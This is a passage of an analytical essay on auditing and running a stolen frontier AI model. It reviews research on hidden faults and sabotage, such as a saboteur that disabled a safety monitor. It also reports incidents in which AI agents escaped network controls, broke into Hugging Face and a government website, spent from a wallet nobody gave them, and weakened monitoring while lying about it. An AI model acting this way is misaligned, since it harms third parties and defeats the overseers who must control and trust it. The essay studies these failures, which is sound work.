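However, published research mostly concerns other models or other versions of the same model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. On copies of the model retrained to conceal a secret word, the tool's descriptions still included the word at 14% to 27% of the points examined. That may well be often enough to reveal it, so such tools can still work after some retraining. But each tool is built for one model, so a thief would need one made for the stolen model, which the developer may never have released.

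Open auditing tools such as Petri are easy to obtain, but their results are harder to interpret. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to score how much models cheated on impossible programming tasks, from 1 to 10. Showing the auditing model an unrelated piece of real software lowered the average score for one pair of auditing and tested models from 4.8 to 1.3. Showing it records of the tested model's earlier behaviour raised another pair's score from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase from such records came from a short description of the test that accompanied them. A test office that wanted good news could therefore choose the set-up with the lowest score without falsifying any results.

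The operator could also have AI models do the auditing, which would add many testers without increasing the risk of a leak. The stolen model may be the most capable one it has, but a suspect model can't be trusted to audit itself. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, give two examples from simulated tasks at Anthropic. A model trained for sabotage had to repair a crashing safety monitor, and its repair switched off all detection of misbehaviour. A model not trained for sabotage gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The operator could use a different model as the auditor, though it may be weaker than the one it checks.

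Treutlein and colleagues also provide the best evidence that in-house testing can work. They gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of them saboteurs, along with the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours. The AI auditor alone flagged only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but omitted it when summarising thousands of them. However, the saboteurs did not try to hide, and the researcher did similar work on Anthropic's real releases. Results are much worse when the fault is a well-hidden loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits by conversation failed to reveal such a loyalty when the auditors did not know whom the model favoured, and seldom succeeded even when they did. Checks of the training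 data did find suspicious examples.

AI auditors also raise false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) asked one to find a hidden goal in an ordinary Llama model that had none. The auditor read 50 of the model's answers at a time. It wrongly reported a goal about half the time under two sets of instructions for the tested model, and 92% of the time under a third set, which forbade the model to deny having a goal. Most of these goals were vague, such as keeping users engaged, so a sensible human reader could dismiss many of them.

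Suppose 50 out of 1,000 stolen models have a hidden fault. An auditor catches 58% of the faulty models, as the best tool in AuditBench did, but also reports a fault in half of the sound ones. The auditor would then correctly flag 29 models and raise false alarms about 475.

| | Faulty models | Sound models | Share that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Auditor reports a fault | 29 | 475 | 5.8% |
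| Auditor reports none | 21 | 475 | 4.2% |

The operator has learned almost nothing about whether its model is faulty. These figures combine different experiments and an invented starting rate, and a human who checked each alarm could do much better. But if most alarms turn out to be false, officials who don't want to stop the programme have a good excuse to ignore the next one.

AI can help more with repairs. In August 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that search the literature, propose a remedy, retrain a model for about half an hour, and repeat until the model's test scores improve. The agents work on one known failure at a time and need an objective test for it. A secret operator could use similar agents to fix emergent misalignment now that researchers have described it, but not a fault that nobody has identified.

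### How a state team would differ

A state could put far more effort into testing than these experiments did. Taylor and colleagues' testing team had three or four people with 240 hours between them, while an intelligence service could assign a hundred people for a year. The AuditBench investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and much stronger ones have since become available. The success rates in these studies therefore probably understate what a well-funded team could achieve at the end of 2026.

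A state team would also lack some advantages that the laboratory testers had. Many of the testers specialized in this work, and they knew that at least some of the models probably had a planted fault. Someone checking a stolen model does not know whether there is anything to find, and may stop after finding nothing for a few weeks.

Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that a deliberately hidden fault could be harder to detect than one that arose by accident in training. But a model that had developed its own reasons for hiding its abilities might adapt to the tests, which their models could not do. They had only ten models and one team of testers across their trial and final games, so they do not offer a general detection rate even for their own methods. No published experiment has tested a state team, and a state that ran one on a stolen model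 would have good reason to keep the result secret.

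## The record of AI developers and government users

Companies that run frontier models have no list of planted faults to check their testers' work against, and the faults their testers miss do real damage. These companies are also a favourable case for relying on self-interest, because they know their models best and could lose customers. If they still miss faults or report them late, an operator that stole a model is unlikely to do better unless it uses the model far more cautiously.

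### A break-in by an unreleased model

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. One was a research model that the company never intended to release and that had weaker safeguards than its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how copies of this model, working as agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves), got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to their test questions. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

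An OpenAI team had seen signs of trouble in late May, when an agent used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. The security team repaired it, unintentionally erasing the message board, and testing resumed. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or realise how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the break-in the next day. The company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

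Nothing in this account suggests that anyone suppressed the May observation. One team had it while another needed it. A secret operator that restricts its staff to the information they need would make this kind of failure more likely.

OpenAI's self-interest did have an effect. Its alarm went off, though about nine days after the agents had started using Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI then locked away the research model's weights, let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and delayed the training of its frontier models, which is expensive for a company in a race. But it took these precautions after another firm had suffered the damage, and a secret operator in the same position could have read Hugging Face's announcement, recognised its own agents and said nothing.

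OpenAI could also look for the cause in its training records, which showed that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had rewarded them. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A thief could learn from this not to leave agents working indefinitely on impossible tasks, but it could not search a stolen model's training records for other bad habits unless it had stolen the records too.

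### Nineteen published cases

OpenAI was slower to admit that its agents had also taken over a German wiki as a message board, confirming it only after Reuters reported it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks. SiliconANGLE reports that the company said it had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident but saw the wiki as another example of a kind of misbehaviour it had already documented. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events".

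In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents of model misbehavior, along with the first six reports. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). During training, one model left itself notes 27 times to disregard its normal constraints. Other models invented data or sources. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold incidents.

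By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The four newest all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The agent had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. A second model that graded the agent's work marked some of the resulting answers as correct. In another case, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent money from it to complete a task.

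In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent got into the computers behind a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) and AFP's *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) date the breach to June, while an Associated Press story, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), dates it to 18 July. According to AFP, OpenAI was running exercises to rate its models at the time. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a department's general address. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach, and officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them in late September.

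The agent saw aggregated statistics but no patient's records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The government closed the website, moved the data to more secure systems and opened an inquiry, which will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. OpenAI showed the government the flaw its agent had exploited. A secret operator would not have sent even a late email, and the flaw would have stayed open to other intruders.

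On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that two agents doing routine coding work had weakened the company's safety monitoring earlier that month, and that one of them had falsely denied doing so. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that the company did not rank these cases among its most severe. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been "benign" but too persistent, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), and conceded that it had no satisfying explanation.

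| Case | Who noticed | Time before OpenAI disclosed it | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 8 weeks from the first signs | Hugging Face, and OpenAI through delayed training |
| German wiki | OpenAI; Reuters reported it first | Weeks after its leaders knew | The wiki's hosts |
| Medicare website | OpenAI | 8 to 14 weeks from the breach | The Australian government |
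| Cryptocurrency wallet | OpenAI, in September | About 16 weeks from the payment | The wallet's owner |
| Weakened monitoring | OpenAI | About 2 weeks | OpenAI |

OpenAI disclosed the problem with its own monitoring much faster than problems were disclosed in the cases where outsiders bore the harm. The economics of externalities would predict this, but the speed may also reflect the company's procedures. By October it had extended its monitoring to all training and testing, and it had a procedure for publishing what it found. Five cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

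The record can also be read as more favourable to self-regulation. OpenAI found many of these cases itself, and outsiders would probably never have heard of some of them, such as the notes a model wrote to itself in training. A company that cared only about its image could have kept them secret. In July the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model while it built new safeguards, and for explaining why in detail. However, OpenAI's regular disclosures began only after the Hugging Face break-in and the reporting on the wiki. Outside pressure therefore probably explains some of the openness, and a secret operator would not face that pressure.

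The number 19 is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published how many tasks OpenAI's agents carried out over the same months. It is also not a fair basis for comparing companies. A developer that had 40 incidents and found half of them would report 20, while one that had 200 and found a twentieth would report 10. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers keep agents' activity logs, along with details of the system and its tools, and give them to investigators on request, because public accounts of an incident rarely contain enough to establish its cause. A secret operator would have its own logs, so it could investigate the accidents it noticed better than any outsider could.

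### Use inside the company before release

The model that broke into Hugging Face had no customers. The closest publicly known parallel to a secret operator is a developer that uses such a model internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define this "internal deployment" as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected the most capable systems to appear inside companies first, and some never to be released. A model that can do AI research is very valuable to its developer, which can use it to build the next one, and selling access would help competitors catch up.

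When Stix and colleagues wrote, hardly anyone outside the companies knew how they used such models. They considered it plausible that firms applied fewer safeguards internally than in public products, but acknowledged there was no public evidence either way. OpenAI's account of the July incident later provided some evidence. The company had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do, which is a reasonable aim for a test, but the harm still reached another company.

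A company's internal use of a model resembles a thief's use of a stolen one in that no customer complains, outside testers usually cannot see the model, and a small group decides which risks to accept. Most of the differences favour the company. Its staff can resign and talk to reporters, and an injured party such as Hugging Face has someone to hold responsible. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries.

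Neither the law nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI spells out what those summaries should contain about internal models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes questions about what the models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who oversees the use. A developer would report, for instance, how long its models work without human direction, how many changes to its training system a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to train a model to fool its monitors.

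Charnock and colleagues also count a publicly available model as internally deployed if its developer relies on it for sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models. This broader definition suits a stolen model well, because a service might steal a model that anyone can buy access to and then use it in ways that no customer does.

An intelligence service could ask the same questions about its own programme in secret, but nobody outside would check its answers. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had built those systems to protect itself and had a strong reason to want them to work. This single exercise does not show how long Anthropic's own staff would have needed to find the same weaknesses,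 but it is some evidence that a fresh attacker is useful. A state could get part of that benefit by bringing in a cleared team from another agency.

Stix and colleagues recommend something similar inside companies, with one team to supervise the technical side of internal deployment and a separate board to oversee the decisions. They also want developers to share test results with cleared staff and government agencies, and to plan for emergencies with governments. A state programme could adopt the first recommendation in full, but the others assume that the government is separate from the developer.

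### Getting used to warning signs

Developers that see many small failures may stop treating them as warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen seal damage on earlier flights, but the shuttle returned safely each time and the damage came to look acceptable.

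*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same drift is under way at AI companies. It describes four mechanisms. Pressure to deliver makes people who urge caution prove that a product is dangerous, when its supporters should have to prove it safe. Past success creates false confidence. The division of labour keeps warnings from reaching people who could act on them, which the paper calls structural secrecy. And regulators come to depend on the companies they regulate.

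The historical part of this argument is well supported. Official inquiries thoroughly investigated *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found such drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. The three cases show how an organisation can drift, but not how often drift leads to disaster, because Barkett and colleagues chose cases that ended in one.

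The evidence on AI companies is thinner. Safety researchers have left and complained in public, and companies write and enforce most of their own safety policies. The claim that the burden of proof has shifted at these companies has much weaker support. The sources cited for it include Armstrong and colleagues' race model and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which describe what competition might do but contain no observations of how a laboratory decides to release a model. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their contribution conceptual and writing that "consistency is not proof", because the same departures and policy changes would fit companies that were learning from experience.

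Barkett and colleagues suggest a test that could distinguish companies learning from standards eroding. Learning should lead companies to change their safety policies after new findings about risk, whereas erosion should make the policies more permissive after moves by competitors. They leave the test for future work, though the revision histories are public and a researcher could do it now.

OpenAI's record is more direct evidence than most of the evidence cited. A team saw agents misbehave in May, but the leaders who dealt with the server in July did not know about it, which is a clear case of structural secrecy. OpenAI said it did not announce the wiki case because it had documented such behaviour before, and that reason is close to what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Mowshowitz had the same worry about observers in general, writing, "We have become numb to all this." However,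 OpenAI restricted internet access and tightened its monitoring after the summer, which an organisation that had fully accepted the behaviour as normal would not have done.

One of the four mechanisms needs a correction, because the absence of disaster is evidence of safety, though people tend to overrate it. Barkett and colleagues call treating it as evidence logically invalid. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. If each flight had carried a 20% risk, 24 successes in a row would have been very unlikely (about 1 in 200), so the early record ruled out a danger that large. It was still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of about 12% per flight, and few managers would have launched on those odds. A secret operator that had used a stolen model on 24 hacking missions without an accident would likewise be unable to rule out a 12% risk on the next one.

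Barkett and colleagues also admit that they treat companies and states as the same kind of organisation. The pressure to deliver and the division of labour probably apply at least as strongly to an intelligence service as to a company. The fourth mechanism hardly applies, because a secret operator has no regulator whose independence could weaken.

### Governments as users

The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the game on sandbagging, is an example of a government body losing control of agents even though safety is its whole purpose. In one of its tests, agents had to break into simulated computer networks. The institute gave them live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the safeguards that block hacking. According to OpenAI, there were 19 events in which agents acted outside the networks they had permission to attack. (These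 are separate from the 19 cases on OpenAI's own list.) Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved models from another laboratory. The institute's experts presumably knew that agents could misbehave, but the limits they intended did not hold.

Some of an intelligence service's security practices could help prevent accidents. It keeps its most sensitive computers off the internet, limits what each employee can see and watches its staff for traitors, and it could treat an AI agent as another potential insider threat. An agent that misbehaved as OpenAI's did could not have broken into an outside company from an isolated network. But network isolation no longer protects outsiders when the service uses the model for hacking, because the model then has to reach foreign networks.

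Armed forces also have a long tradition of testing. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, fear that armed forces are abandoning it. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, traces the tradition to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later asked how much risk from nuclear power a society should accept. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought engineers should estimate the risk and elected representatives should decide what was acceptable.

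Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations invoke a race with China to justify putting general-purpose models into military systems without the evidence that engineers would demand of other safety-critical equipment. They say the resulting weaknesses would endanger American soldiers and infrastructure first. If they are right, an armed force can lower its standards even where it bears much of the harm, which challenges Horowitz's expectation that armed forces will insist on systems that work. Their case is mainly historical and conceptual, and they do not measure how much testing any particular system has lost.

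They also report Starr's observation that autocracies and military organisations judge risk mainly by its effect on the regime or institution, while democracies also weigh the harm to each individual. The people running a secret programme in a democracy would tend to judge risk in the first way, because those at risk cannot object to something they do not know about.

### Haste and caution in Washington

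American policy since 2025 gives some support to Khlaaf and Myers West. Congress created the Pentagon's office for operational testing in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's buyers would judge whether it works in realistic conditions. The office reports to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and give up its contractors. He argued that much of its work duplicated testing elsewhere in the armed forces and that the change would save over $300 million a year.

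Hegseth's argument may be partly right, since the army, navy and air force have their own test organisations. But those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons. The episode also shows how fragile an internal check is, since the head of the Pentagon could halve its most independent test office with a memorandum. Congress and the public found out about the cut because the office's existence is public.

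In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for putting new commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release. It also set up a board to waive rules that no law requires, and declared that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. An official who accepts that judgement will see each week of testing as a harm to national security. The judgement could be correct for a tool that drafts routine documents, but the Hugging Face break-in six months later is a reason to doubt it for an agent with access to other people's networks.

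American policy also includes precautions. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for realistic testing of autonomous weapons and a review by senior officials before development and again before use. Commanders may also resist orders from the top to hurry because, as Horowitz observed, they hesitate to use AI they cannot fully validate.

### Chinese writing on reliability and control

China's armed forces publish no equivalent of the American test office's annual reports, so outsiders depend largely on official statements and professional journals. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese articles on AI and war. Many of the Chinese specialists doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for the battlefield, and worried about poor data and vulnerability to attack. They were mostly writing for colleagues, so their concern is more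 credible than it would be in a diplomatic speech.

Official Chinese policy has similar themes. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese standards committee's AI safety framework of September 2025 includes preventing loss of control among its principles, though it covers civilian AI. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government urged states to be prudent with military AI and keep weapons under human control.

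The Chinese Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan, published in October 2025, also called for building unmanned and "intelligent" forces faster. Chinese leaders, like American leaders, therefore want both control and speed, and public documents do not show which takes priority when a test delays a programme. In February 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI that about 35 other countries supported at a conference in Spain.

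Both sides are cautious mainly about weapons, especially nuclear weapons. The American directive of 2023 expressly exempts autonomous tools for cyber operations, which are among the most likely uses for a stolen model.
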